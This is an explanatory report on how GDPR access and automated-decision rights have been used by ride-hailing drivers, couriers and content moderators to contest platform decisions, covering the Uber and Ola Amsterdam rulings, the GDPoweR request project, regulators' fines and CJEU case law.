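# Have Algorithmic Transparency Rights Helped People Contest Decisions?

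## The rights to information, and what it means to contest a decision

Algorithmic transparency rights are legal rights to learn what information an organisation holds about a person, whether its software has made a decision about that person, and how. In Europe, most of these rights come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, which has been in force since May 2018 and is also part of UK law in amended form. Anyone whose data an organisation handles has these rights, including loan applicants and job seekers. Ride-hailing drivers and delivery couriers, whose work is organised through an app, have used them most to contest decisions.

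One such driver might find that the app has stopped offering trips and shows a message giving suspected fraud as the reason. This is a deactivation, a temporary or permanent block on the account that stops the driver earning there. *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) recounts how Uber told the Amsterdam District Court, in a case decided in March 2021, that such a block can come about. Uber's software sends a signal of potential fraud, and an "Operational Risk team" decides whether to end the driver's access. To fight the block, the driver needs to know which trips set off the signal and whether the records of them are right. It also matters what pattern the software treats as fraud, because an honest driver might produce the same one, and whether someone on the team studied the case and could have overruled the signal. Without some of this information,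 the driver can only deny fraud in general.

### What a person can find out

Companies must give drivers some information without being asked. Article 13 GDPR covers data that a company collects from the person directly, and requires a notice at the time of collection. Article 14 covers data from other sources, such as a passenger's complaint, and requires a notice within a month at most. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, requires both notices to disclose any automated decision-making of the kind that Article 22 restricts, with "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the consequences the company foresees for the person. Because the company gives the Article 13 notice before anything has gone wrong, it can tell a driver that software looks for fraud but can hardly explain why the software later flagged that driver.

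Under Article 15, a person may make an access request, which asks a company whether it is using their data. If it is, the company must supply a copy and state its purposes, who receives the data, how long it expects to keep them and, where someone else supplied them, what it knows about the source. The copy must not harm the rights of others, which could matter where a complaint would identify the passenger who made it. Custers and Heijne (2022) call access essential for using the other data rights. For example, Article 16 entitles a driver to have inaccurate data corrected, but a driver who has never seen the trip log cannot point to the error in it.

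Article 15(1)(h) adds the right to an explanation, in the same words as the notices. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose readings of EU law bind national courts, ruled on what those words require. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press summary of the ruling, the company must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. Telling the person how far different data would have changed the result may help. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed material to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

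### When software decides alone

The law requires this explanation "at least" for decisions that fall under Article 22, so the article's scope matters. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU set out three conditions that must all be met for the article to apply. There must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects for the person or affect them to a similarly significant degree.

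The claimant in that case, OQ, was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score was itself a decision, because lenders drew strongly on it and almost always refused an applicant whose score was too low. On SCHUFA's view, the agency would owe a refused applicant no explanation because it had not made the decision, and the lender generally would not have the information needed to explain the score. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a company can breach it even if the person never objects.

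The prohibition has three exceptions. A company may let software decide where this is necessary for a contract with the person, where EU or national law authorises it, or where the person has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must provide safeguards, and the CJEU held that these must include at least the same three rights. Article 22 also bars decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or trade union membership, with narrow exceptions.

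Whether a decision is solely automated depends on what the people working with the software do. According to *Algorithmic information in the workplace* (Galdon Clavell, Ginès i Fabrellas and colleagues, 2022), a guide that a committee of experts wrote for Spain's labour ministry, a reviewer should be competent, have authority over the decision and have all the available information. The reviewer also needs enough time to use them. Someone who merely repeats the software's answer does not count. Human involvement of this sort takes a decision outside Article 22. Article 22(3) separately guarantees human intervention after a decision, when a person asks someone at the company to review what the software decided.

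If the risk team really reviewed the fraud signal, the blocked driver loses the Article 22 safeguards and may lose the explanation too, even though the team's decision can be just as opaque to the driver as an automated one. This happened in Amsterdam in 2021, when the court refused drivers access to the logic behind the signal. On appeal in 2023, however, judges treated deactivations over suspected fraud as automated decisions (Biber, 2024, *Between Humans and Machines*). In either case, the driver keeps the right to a copy of their own data.

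Article 22(3) does not define "contest". It sets no deadline, does not specify what must happen when an objection is well founded, and leaves the company that made the decision to reconsider it. For a driver, contesting has to cover any challenge put to someone with the power to change the outcome, whether at the company, at a public authority or in court, and on any applicable legal ground.

These rules are changing. The UK has replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D (Eduverse, *Automated individual decision-making*). On 21 October 2026, EU national governments agreed their position on amending the data protection rules (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The digital rights network EDRi (2026) reads the European Commission's original proposal as allowing companies to refuse or charge for access requests on several new grounds, including that a request does not solely serve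 data protection purposes.

### Who enforces the rights

A driver who gets no answer, or a poor one, can go to court or to a data protection authority, the national regulator for the GDPR. Under Article 79, the driver can sue the company in a country where it has an establishment or, in general, in the country where the driver lives. Complaining to an authority is free, and the authority must investigate "to the extent appropriate". If it does not handle the complaint, or tells the driver nothing about it within three months, the driver can take the authority to court under Article 78. The driver may also authorize a non-profit body active in data protection to do all this on their behalf.

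Authorities have far stronger investigative powers than any driver. They can demand information, carry out audits, and enter premises to examine the equipment that processes the data. They can then order a company to answer an access request or change its processing, ban the processing, or impose a fine.

Cross-border cases take longer to settle because several authorities take part in the decision. According to ISW Legal's *Competence of the lead supervisory authority*, the lead authority is the one in the country where the company has its main establishment. If a driver in Lyon complains to the French authority about a company whose main establishment is in Amsterdam, the Dutch authority will normally handle the case. It sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the Dutch authority accepts an objection, it circulates a revised draft for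 two more weeks. If it does not, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board, on which every national authority sits. The Board has one month to reach a binding decision by a two-thirds majority, can take a second month for complex matters, and after that has two weeks to decide by simple majority. These deadlines apply only once there is a draft. Article 60 sets no fixed deadline for the investigation before that, but requires the lead authority to act "without delay". Where a case substantially affects people in one country only, the local authority may keep it, unless the lead authority decides within three weeks to take it over.

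### A works council's right compared with an individual's

The rights discussed so far belong to individuals and concern their own data. A works council, the elected body that represents a company's employees, can hold a right of its own. Spain's Workers' Statute, for instance, obliges employers to tell employee representatives the "parameters, rules and instructions" of algorithms that affect working conditions or access to jobs. The council need not show that the software has harmed anyone, so it can bargain over a rule before the rule does harm, whereas an individual usually learns of it afterwards. According to Ius Laboris' *Algorithms, artificial intelligence and employees' right to information in Spain and beyond*, the duty also covers decisions that an algorithm shapes only in part, so it matters little whether a manager made the final decision. But the right doesn't help workers in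 a company without elected representatives, and it covers how the system works, not why a particular courier lost an account.

### Five kinds of disclosure

Companies, courts and campaigners use "transparency" for several different things, which help a driver in different ways.

1. A person's own data. For the driver this means trip records, locations, ratings and complaints. They can expose a false entry, but seldom show what the company made of the entries.
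2. The reasons for one decision. Ola, a competitor of Uber, automatically docked drivers' pay for rides that its system judged invalid. The Amsterdam court ordered it to tell them the main criteria and the role each had played, so that they could check whether the deductions were correct and lawful, as Gellert and colleagues report.
3. A description of the system. Galdon Clavell and colleagues sketch a simplified delivery app that rules out riders more than a kilometre from the restaurant and ranks the rest half on distance and half on how often they were available at busy times in the past two weeks. A rider who knows this can object to the formula, yet still cannot tell whether the app counted their own hours correctly.
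4. Outcomes across many people. In the Austrian dispute behind the CJEU's 2025 ruling, a court-appointed expert wanted the credit agency to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after the disputed one. The customer could then have checked her own score against them. The full judgment, on the case-law archive BAILII, sets out the expert's demands.
5. Inspection of the system by a court, regulator or auditor. The driver may never see what the inspectors see. But inspection is the most direct check on whether the company has described its software truthfully.

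### Four levels of outcome

A disclosure can have four levels of result: information received, a fault or breach established, a remedy for the person, and a changed practice. If the company sends the blocked driver the trip log, the driver has received information. If the log contains another driver's cancelled trips, or a court finds that the company withheld data it owed, that establishes a fault or breach. A remedy would be a reopened account or payment for lost earnings. If the company rewrites its fraud rule so that other drivers avoid the same mistake, it has changed its practice. Cases can skip levels. A company may reopen an account without admitting anything, and an authority may force a change that comes too late for the driver who complained.

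The Austrian case shows how wide the gap between the levels can be. A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk in an automated assessment. The data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic. The agency went to court and lost. In October 2019 a federal court found that it had breached Article 15(1)(h), and that ruling became final. CK then applied to have the ruling enforced, but the City of Vienna refused, holding that the agency had done its duty, though the agency had told her nothing more since the ruling. The information she did have was suspect because, according to BAILII's text of the judgment, it showed her credit standing as very good, while the actual profiling had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. She sued again, and the CJEU was still deciding what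 the agency had to tell her more than five years after the federal court found the breach.

### Why counts mislead, and which cases become known

In a tally, CK's case would appear as several successes, including an order from the authority and a final judgment in her favour. Counts of requests are also misleading because people make requests for different purposes. Some of the Amsterdam drivers wanted their data to prove that they were employees, and had no single decision to overturn. A fine pays the driver nothing, and Article 58 lets an authority impose one either in addition to an order to put things right or instead of it. The total of fines therefore doesn't show whether anybody got an account back.

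The known cases are also a selected sample. A dispute becomes visible when someone has the stamina or backing to reach a judgment, or when a union or campaign group publishes it. Drivers who gave up or found other work mostly leave no record, which makes the rights look more useful than they are. Settlements have the opposite effect, because a company facing a strong claim has every reason to settle before a court rules, and the driver's success then goes unrecorded. It is hard to say which effect is larger. Rulings also depend on how the parties argued. The Amsterdam court accepted Uber's account of its risk team because the drivers had not disputed it, and Dutch civil procedure treats an undisputed statement as proven, so the judgment is weak evidence of what the team did. Published cases can show that a given kind of disclosure can lead to a remedy, and by what steps. Calculating a success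 rate would require the number of drivers whom platforms blocked and the number who tried to object, and court judgments contain neither.

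## Personal data access requests: what workers ask for and what they receive

Research projects that helped people make access requests and recorded what happened include some of the workers whom court judgments leave out. One such project, the EU-funded GDPoweR, studied food delivery and ride-hailing in Austria, Belgium, France, Poland and Spain from October 2023 to September 2025. Its teams held workshops, often with unions, handed out standard templates, and asked workers to donate whatever the platforms sent back. *GDPoweR* (Rodríguez Fernández and Geyer, 2025) compares the results.

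### From request to reply

The template asked each platform for a copy of the worker's data under Article 15, for the same data in a machine-readable format under Article 20, and for information on any automated decisions under Article 22. Uber and the delivery company Lieferando take requests through online portals, while Bolt and Deliveroo ask for an email to their data protection officer. Some portals limit the number of words or don't accept attachments, so a worker cannot submit the full template. Uber also offers an in-app download, but it usually covers only part of the data.

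The platform may then check who is asking. This is reasonable because the file can contain a home address and a detailed record of the worker's movements, but many requests stall at this step. In one of the Amsterdam cases of March 2021, a driver did not respond when Uber asked for proof of identity. The court accepted that Uber had too little information to deal with the request, according to an extract on Zwenneblog (2022). In France, some GDPoweR participants received identity checks with short deadlines and had to start again if they missed the deadline. Platforms refused other French requests because they suspected that a third party had made them. In Belgium, Uber emailed several workers asking them to confirm or restate their request, and those who misunderstood the message received nothing.

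A company has one month to answer, and may take two more if the request is complex. Guidelines from the European Data Protection Board let the company pause the deadline while it waits for proof of identity or for the person to specify what they want, as long as it asked without undue delay. Some Belgian workers waited the full three months. One company then sent a temporary download link, which one worker overlooked. A blocked driver may go three months without earnings before receiving any data on which to base an objection.

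### Who asked, and who got an answer

Rodríguez Fernández and Geyer's figures are hard to compare across countries because the teams recruited workers in different ways and did not all count the same things.

| Country | Workers who made requests | What came back |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | At least 16 delivery riders | 10 datasets |
| Belgium | 9 | 9 datasets |
| France | Total not given | 75 datasets (61 from Uber drivers, 8 from Bolt drivers, 6 from couriers) |
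| Poland | 12 | 9 datasets donated |
| Spain | 35 by one count, 32 by another | 10 answers |

Only the Spanish row can be read as a response rate, because workers elsewhere may have received files without sharing them with the researchers. On either count, platforms answered fewer than a third of the Spanish requests, even though the team had collected signed forms and sent them by certified mail after workers' own attempts failed. The Austrian and Belgian teams found no request that a platform had refused outright or ignored. All of these workers had help that most drivers lack, so an unaided driver would probably do worse.

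Many workers dropped out before making a request. About 30 riders came to the workshop in Vienna, and roughly half are known to have made a request. Only one taxi driver attended the equivalent event. Some workers had never heard of the right to request their data, and others saw no use for it. One Uber driver in Austria said the app already showed past trips and earnings.

Others were afraid to make a request. Workers in all five countries told the researchers that a platform might treat a request as hostile and block them or send them worse jobs. Requests cannot be anonymous, and self-employed drivers have no guaranteed work, so a platform could retaliate without formally dismissing them. One French driver reported a sharp drop in activity just after making a request. The researchers found no direct evidence of retaliation and warn against reading much into that account, but whether or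 not the fear is justified, it keeps people from making requests. Couriers who use somebody else's account because they lack a work permit have a further reason to avoid an identity check.

The researchers had more success with works council members, who have some protection, and with people who had left or were about to leave. In Belgium, most of the interested workers had already lost their accounts. Workers therefore use the right to access mainly when they risk little by doing so, often after the decision they might have wanted to prevent.

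### What the files contain and what they lack

Most files held contact details, working times, payments, messages and records of how the worker used the app. Some were very detailed. Foodora's Austrian files recorded a rider's position every 30 seconds over more than six months, and Wolt's recorded it several times a minute. Uber's payment records in France split each fare into components such as time and distance, the multiplier for busy periods, tolls and Uber's commission. Several platforms also disclosed customer ratings or the share of jobs the worker had accepted.

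Workers who received their data could not always read it. Foodora in Austria and Glovo in Spain sent tables as PDF files, some hundreds of pages long, with the location on one page and the matching time on another. Wolt used a format that programmers know well but few couriers do. In Poland and France, the researchers found that the files lacked the explanations needed to understand them.

Many files were probably also incomplete. Uber's Belgian file contained no location data, though Uber supplied it in France. In Austria, workers received more data after they complained to the data protection authority. Some had also seen the company's internal systems and knew that these held more than it had sent. WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a case summary, reports that Uber gave the Amsterdam drivers some digital files, which they considered insufficient. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*,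 in the case that the appeal court decided two years later, Uber answered a request for more data with a general description of it. A gap does not always mean that a company is hiding something, because Article 15 covers only the data that the company still holds about an identifiable person, and it may have deleted or anonymised the rest.

Companies most often leave out the data that would be most useful for contesting a decision, namely their own conclusions about the worker, such as scores, fraud flags and the notes of staff who reviewed the account. An employment tribunal found that Bolt gave drivers with higher scores priority for work. Worker Info Exchange, a British organisation that helps gig workers obtain their data, reports that Bolt did not include this score in any of its answers to the organisation's requests. Article 15 can cover such scores. Eurofound's *Ola does not need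 to provide further information or data to drivers* reports that in March 2021 the Amsterdam court ordered Ola to give drivers access to the information behind its "earning profile" and "fraud probability score". The same court considered the drivers' request for all their personal data too general. A request that names a specific score is therefore more likely to succeed, but workers can only name a score if they know it exists.

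### The Dutch fine against Uber

Regulators have acted on how platforms answer requests. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined Uber €10 million in its *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber* of 11 December 2023. The case began in June 2020, when a French human rights organisation complained to the French authority on behalf of 21 drivers. Another 151 joined later. The French authority passed the complaint to the Netherlands, where Uber has its main European establishment.

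The authority started with the request form. To reach it in the app, a driver had to go through "Help", "Account and app issues", "Legal concerns" and "Request your personal Uber data", then submit a privacy inquiry and log in. Uber argued that the GDPR sets no maximum number of steps and that an average driver would find the form even after six taps. The authority agreed that a small screen needs layered menus, but objected to combining so many steps with labels that do not obviously lead to a data request. Uber ended this breach in February 2022 by adding a "Privacy Center" to the app.

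Another breach concerned the format of the data. Uber sent CSV files, which store a table as lines of text with commas between the values. In France and the Netherlands the comma is also the decimal mark, so a spreadsheet program may fail to split the lines into columns. Uber replied that CSV is easier to analyse than PDF and that drivers could look up how to open it. The authority found that Uber had broken the law by leaving drivers to work out for themselves how to display the files, though it did not object to CSV itself.

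Uber explained the values in these files in a 26-page guide, which it offered only in English until June 2022. Uber argued that French drivers sit an exam that tests English at level A2, a fairly basic level. The authority found that candidates could make up for a poor English mark in other subjects, and that A2 is enough to read a menu or a timetable but not a technical guide to telematics and device data.

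These failings accounted for half of the fine. The other half was for Uber's privacy statement, which was too vague about how long Uber kept data and about transfers outside Europe, and did not expressly mention the right to data portability. The authority rated the breaches as low in seriousness, partly because it saw no sign of substantial harm and because some drivers could open and understand the files anyway. Each half was €5 million, about 0.42% of the legal maximum. Uber could object to the decision and then appeal to a court, and it is unclear whether the fine still stands.

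The case changed Uber's practice in 2022, over a year before the fine, so the complaint and the investigation probably had more effect than the penalty. But the authority made no finding that Uber had left data out. A driver who used the improved form could still receive a readable file without the fraud flag that had led Uber to close their account.

### Content moderators in Kenya and Nigeria

Workers outside Europe have used access requests to seek their own employment contracts. In *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026) worked with five people who had moderated content for large technology platforms through outsourcing companies. Three in Kenya wrote to Teleperformance, which is based in Paris, and two in Nigeria wrote to Sama, a San Francisco company with offices in the Netherlands. Each worker first asked whether the company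 held data about them, then sent a detailed request and followed up to three times. The process lasted from November 2024 to March 2025.

Both companies initially replied that Kenyan law applied, not the GDPR. When the workers pointed to the companies' European operations, both supplied at least some data. No court decided whether the GDPR covered these workers, so another company could still contest the point.

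Four of the five received a contract or a letter of appointment, and the two Sama workers also received the non-disclosure agreements they had signed. None of them had received copies when they were hired. Teleperformance sent the fifth worker no contract. It gave its three former employees a link to their payslips, but two no longer had a login and the third could not download them. Sama sent one worker a non-disclosure agreement without the page containing clauses 4 to 11, and supplied that page only after a second request.

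The timing of a request also mattered. Teleperformance told one worker that it had deleted appraisals, attendance records and other files, as it does some time after an employee leaves. GDPoweR found that workers can be afraid to make requests. Those who wait until they have left, because asking is then safer, may find that the most useful records are gone.

The documents did show that Teleperformance had hired two of the workers as customer service representatives, although their work included content moderation. Bonuses of up to 20% of monthly pay depended on targets that the contracts did not specify. Sama's non-disclosure agreements covered information about working conditions and remained binding for five years after the job ended, so a worker who wants to use the documents in a dispute may need a lawyer first. Tighanimine and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept. It shows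 that a request can produce documents with legal weight, but none of the five workers had yet used them to obtain a remedy.

### Why unions moved to batches, and how platforms resisted

The moderators had a data protection specialist to help draft their letters. Most workers have no such help, which is one reason unions began to organise requests in batches. ADCU, a British union for app drivers and couriers, tells workers that Uber blocks and delays individual requests and then supplies incomplete data. It invites them to join, for free, "one massive request" that it has arranged with Worker Info Exchange and an Amsterdam law firm. Uber still sends each driver their own file, and the union helps check that nothing is missing. This is easier with many files, because a field that appears in one driver's data but not in another's is a sign that Uber holds more than it sent.

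The number of requests grew quickly. In a 2021 report, Worker Info Exchange counted more than 500 requests in eight months to seven companies, including Amazon Flex, Deliveroo and Uber. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reprints extracts from the report in *NGO Worker Info Exchange publishes new report on data driven exploitation*.

Worker Info Exchange's *Public consultation reference 01/2022 on data subject rights* (2022), a submission to European regulators, describes several ways platforms resisted data requests. Each worker signed a mandate and proved their identity through a commercial checking service, but most platforms refused to accept this. Uber contacted workers directly after the organisation wrote on their behalf, which the organisation regarded as intimidation. Many platforms accepted requests only through their own app, which shuts out representatives and leaves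 the record of the correspondence with the company, which can delete it. Uber also limited some device data to one month.

Worker Info Exchange is a campaigning organisation in dispute with these companies, so its account is one-sided. But the GDPoweR teams independently met some of the same obstacles, including refusals over suspected third-party involvement and instructions to resend the request through the app. A platform is right to check that it is not giving a driver's location history to an impostor, but it is harder to see why a signed mandate and an identity check should not be enough.

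Even when a batch of access requests succeeds, each request is still an individual claim. *Confronting algorithmic management using subject access requests*, a study of food couriers in Switzerland, cites scholars who criticise data law for protecting individuals and neglecting groups, which they think weakens collective bargaining over algorithms. A union can collect the files, but Article 15 gives it no right to the data of drivers who did not sign up.

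### Is an organised request an abuse of the right?

In Amsterdam, Uber and Ola argued that the drivers were abusing the right of access. The argument has some force. The right exists so that people can see how a company uses their data and check that the use is lawful. If drivers really want material for collective bargaining, the company bears the cost of a large disclosure for a purpose that data protection law was not written to serve. But Article 15 does not require people to give a reason for a request, and the two purposes are hard to separate, since a driver who checks whether the recorded hours are right may well use the answer in a pay claim.

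In March 2021, the District Court rejected the companies' argument that the requests were abusive, as reported in Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*. It still refused parts of what the drivers wanted. In April 2023, the appeal court largely granted the drivers' requests for information about how the algorithms worked, according to Metikoš (2023) in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*.

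In 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered abuse of access requests in a case unrelated to work. Its press summary of the ruling in case C-526/24, *A request for access to one's own personal data* (2026), describes a person living in Austria who subscribed to the newsletter of Brillen Rottler, a German optician, and made an access request thirteen days later. The optician refused, citing reports that this person routinely signed up for newsletters, requested data and then demanded compensation. The person claimed at least €1,000 for the refusal.

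The Court held on 19 March 2026 that even a first request can be abusive. The company must prove that the person made the request to set up a compensation claim under the GDPR, and not to learn about the processing or check that it was lawful. A court should consider whether the person had to provide the data, why they did so, how soon the request followed and how they behaved. A public record of many requests followed by claims can count against them. The Court left the dispute itself to the German court. MLex's *GDPR access requests can be refused only when abuse is demonstrated* (2026) describes such refusals as exceptional and narrowly justified.

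Most drivers look safe on these criteria. They have to give the platform their data in order to work, they have usually worked for some time before they ask, and they want to read the answer. A union that organises hundreds of requests and then sues also seems different from the newsletter subscriber, though a platform might compare the two. Each driver's request concerns a real working relationship, and seeking evidence for a pay or dismissal claim is different from manufacturing a breach of the GDPR. But the ruling gives platforms a ground to cite when they refuse, and a driver would then have to spend time and money disputing it. Proposed EU amendments could add further grounds.

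The same ruling lets workers claim compensation when a platform wrongly refuses their access request, including for uncertainty about whether it has processed their data. They must show that they actually suffered the damage, and they get nothing if their own conduct was its determining cause.

### What a worker's own data can prove

The file a worker receives can be good evidence of how long they worked, which trips they made and what the platform paid for those trips. The GDPoweR researchers used donated files to check whether platforms complied with parts of collective agreements. In France, workers and unions have used such data to argue before a labour tribunal that a self-employed worker was really an employee. They have also answered accusations of unprofessional behaviour with good customer reviews. One French driver's account had been blocked for a year and ten months over what the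 driver called a slander. The driver got it back after making an access request with a union's help, although the union's support may have mattered as much as the data.

Such a file seldom shows why the platform took a decision. Worker Info Exchange describes a courier whom Deliveroo dismissed for taking too long on deliveries. The data contained just three flagged trips, and the human reviewer had missed that on one of them the courier reached the restaurant within seconds. This was strong evidence that the review had been careless. The organisation also inferred that the three flags had automatically triggered the dismissal. That may well be right, but the data cannot confirm it because it does not include the rule for when flags lead to dismissal.

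The French driver who had less work after making a request faces the same difficulty. A trip log would show the drop, but not whether Uber had changed how it treated the driver or fewer passengers had ordered rides. To find out, someone would have to compare the log with those of other drivers in the same area. Researchers at Oxford have similarly pooled Uber drivers' data to study pay.

GDPoweR's template also included a direct question about automated decisions. Lieferando in Austria and every platform in France and Belgium ignored it. Foodora in Austria and Glovo and Just Eat in Spain replied that Article 22 did not apply, because humans took the final decisions or because the automated ones had no significant effect. Wolt in Austria referred to its public transparency report, which lists availability, location, vehicle and special capabilities as the only factors in assigning orders.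 A courier who received no orders could not tell from that list which factor was responsible.

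## Contesting deactivation: when a decision counts as automated

Some platforms told GDPoweR's participants that Article 22 did not apply because a human made the final decision. Four Uber drivers challenged that defence in court in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. According to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021), ADCU filed the case in October 2020 for three drivers in the UK, and an international alliance of app-based transport workers represented a fourth in Lisbon.

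Uber had closed all four accounts for alleged fraud. Van Helden (2021), a Dutch lawyer, describes two kinds of accusation in *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber*. One was that a driver had posed as both driver and passenger to collect cancellation fees. The other was that a driver had manipulated the app to see which trips paid more before accepting them. Uber forbids this because it would let drivers pick out the best trips.

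### From a fraud signal to a closed account

Uber explained its procedure to the District Court. *Big data, artificiële intelligentie & AVG* (Zwenne, 2022) quotes the explanation from the judgment. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's commentary on the later appeal, adds some details about the software.

1. Software called ERAF applies dozens of rules to detect various kinds of fraud, and sends a signal when it finds a possible case.
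2. The system temporarily blocks the driver's access, with no human involved. The block lasts until the driver contacts an Uber employee.
3. Depending on how serious the activity is or how long it has lasted, Uber warns the driver or has an employee on its risk team investigate. Internal protocols list indicators of fraud, and the employee can also use other facts that seem relevant from experience.
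4. If the employee finds a consistent pattern of fraud, the team may close the account. Two employees must agree, and a third investigates if they reach different conclusions.

The drivers saw very little of this. Uber told each of them that the decision was final and it would not reactivate the account. Only the third driver's message described the behaviour that led to the closure. The first, second and fourth drivers learned that Uber considered them fraudsters, but not what they had supposedly done.

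### Why the drivers lost in March 2021

In its judgment of 11 March 2021 (ECLI:NL:RBAMS:2021:1018), the District Court considered the permanent closures and the temporary blocks separately and found no Article 22 decision in either.

For the permanent closures, the court relied on Uber's description of the risk team, which the drivers had not disputed. It found that a specialised team with protocols and a two-person rule amounted to meaningful human involvement, so Uber did not have to explain the software. Gellert and colleagues considered this part of the case clear-cut because a whole team had made the decisions. Computer Weekly reported that Uber presented the ruling as confirmation that its processes had "meaningful human involvement".

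The court accepted that no human took part in the temporary blocks. But it held that they did not affect drivers significantly enough for Article 22, because Uber restored access as soon as the driver got in touch, so a block had no lasting effect. The court again relied on what Uber said at the hearing. If Uber were slow to answer, a driver could lose a week's income rather than an hour or two of work. The Dutch data protection authority was less lenient in 2026, when it fined Uber nearly €825 million over automated suspensions and deactivations, as CNIL's *Automated decisions* describes. Uber denies ever automating permanent deactivations, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions and deactivations*.

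In March 2021, the court did order Uber to give two of the four drivers access to the personal data on which it had based the closures, WageIndicator reports. Uber had not told them which behaviour it regarded as fraud, so they could not tell which of their data it had used. The court ordered access so that they could check whether Uber had used the data correctly and lawfully. This order did not depend on Article 22.

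*Data Subject Rights as a Tool for Platform Worker Resistance* (2023), a book chapter, found "erroneous views in need of revision in the appeal" in the March 2021 rulings. The drivers appealed, and this time disputed Uber's account of the human review.

### What the Court of Appeal found missing

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on 4 April 2023 (ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2023:793). The same day, it decided two related cases about access to data on pay, job allocation and scores.

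The court first decided who had to prove what, in a passage that Zwenne (2023) quotes in *Profilering en geautomatiseerde besluitvorming, andere rechten van betrokkenen, en transparantie*. The drivers had to assert, and if necessary prove, that Uber had based the closures solely on automated processing. But Uber held most of the relevant information, so it had a heavier duty than usual to give reasons for denying this. It could no longer simply state that employees had reviewed the cases.

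Uber said that its risk team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand after a signal. The court asked what those investigations had involved, but Uber did not give a satisfactory answer. Uber did not explain how the human reviewers had influenced the decisions, according to BDK Advokati. The court saw no evidence that Uber had contacted the first, second and fourth drivers or given them a chance to respond. According to WageIndicator, the court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team spoke to a driver after a temporary block and used the conversation to decide whether to close the account.

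The court concluded that the review was not "much more than a purely symbolic act", so the decisions counted as solely automated. They also had the serious effects that Article 22 requires, because Uber had ended its contracts with the drivers, who could no longer work through the app. The quoted translation was given by Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers where one member had advised the drivers' lawyer.

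It was already clear that a reviewer must be able to change the outcome. The Court of Appeal also required evidence that someone had weighed the software's signal in these particular cases. Uber's two-person rule and protocols could not provide that evidence because they showed only how Uber meant the review to work.

The ruling establishes that Uber failed to back up its claim of human review. It is weaker evidence that the Kraków team never really investigated, because the court focused on contact with the driver and could have missed a careful review done without it. An employee could study a driver's trips for an hour, find that the same phone had booked and accepted them, and reasonably conclude that there had been fraud. But Uber was free to describe such work, and presumably had records of who opened which file and what they wrote.

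### Three drivers won and one lost

The first, second and fourth drivers won. The court held that Uber had breached Article 22 by closing their accounts through automated decisions, and Article 15 by refusing to tell them about those decisions.

The third driver's request failed because the court found it plausible enough that a human had really been involved. Uber stated that it had personally interviewed this driver before closing the account, and nobody disputed that. This driver was also the only one whose message from Uber had described the alleged fraud. Uber had therefore treated this driver better than the others in two respects, but the driver did not learn how the software had produced the signal.

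Uber also argued that its fraud rules were trade secrets, and that disclosing them would let fraudsters get around them and competitors copy them. The concern about fraudsters is reasonable, because a driver who knows that the software reacts to five cancelled trips in an hour can stop at four. But the court ruled that the relevant GDPR exception limits the right to a copy of one's data and does not cover information about the existence of automated decision-making. It also found that Uber had not shown that a complete refusal was necessary and proportionate. As Metikoš reads the rulings, the companies could have protected their secrets by disclosing only part of the information.

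Uber had to tell the three drivers which factors it had considered and how much weight it had given each, "at an aggregate level". Metikoš argues that this is a real explanation of the decision, which some scholars had thought the GDPR did not require. A driver would learn, for example, that cancelled trips had counted for more than location data. The driver would not necessarily learn the exact threshold that triggers a signal, and so could not easily use the explanation to evade the rules.

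### The penalty payments of October 2023

Six months later, the drivers still had no explanation. On 5 October 2023, the District Court found that Uber had not complied with the appeal ruling, according to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*. The decision concerned two drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal. ADCU does not mention what happened to the third driver who had won on appeal.

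Uber had sent the two drivers more information about the human review, which the Court of Appeal had already dismissed as symbolic. It had sent nothing meaningful about the profiling, the factors or the logic of the software. It also argued again that the decisions had not been automated, and that it had to protect its security and trade secrets. The court rejected these arguments.

In public, Uber continued to emphasise the human review that followed the software's flags. In a statement reprinted in *Uber slow on algo transparency* (2023), Uber said that trained staff had reviewed the flagged accounts and that the court had confirmed this. The drivers wanted to know why the software had flagged them. According to Personnel Today, Uber answered that "very specific circumstances" had led to the flags, which gave drivers nothing they could check or dispute.

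The judge, R.A. Dudok van Heel, said Uber might be "deliberately trying to withhold certain information" to avoid revealing its business and revenue model, according to Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers*. She made no finding that Uber was doing so.

Uber owed a penalty of €4,000 for each day it failed to comply, and by the day of the ruling the total had reached €584,000, equivalent to 146 days. The appeal ruling had come 184 days earlier, so the penalty seems to have started about five weeks after it, perhaps because Uber had some time to comply first. If the daily amount applied separately to each of the two drivers, the total would be equivalent to 73 days.

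The judge refused to suspend or cap the payments, which she thought could give Uber enough incentive to comply. But a large company might well prefer to pay. At €4,000 a day, not complying for a year would cost Uber €1.46 million, while an explanation given to two drivers could reveal rules that the company applies to all its drivers, and others could then demand the same.

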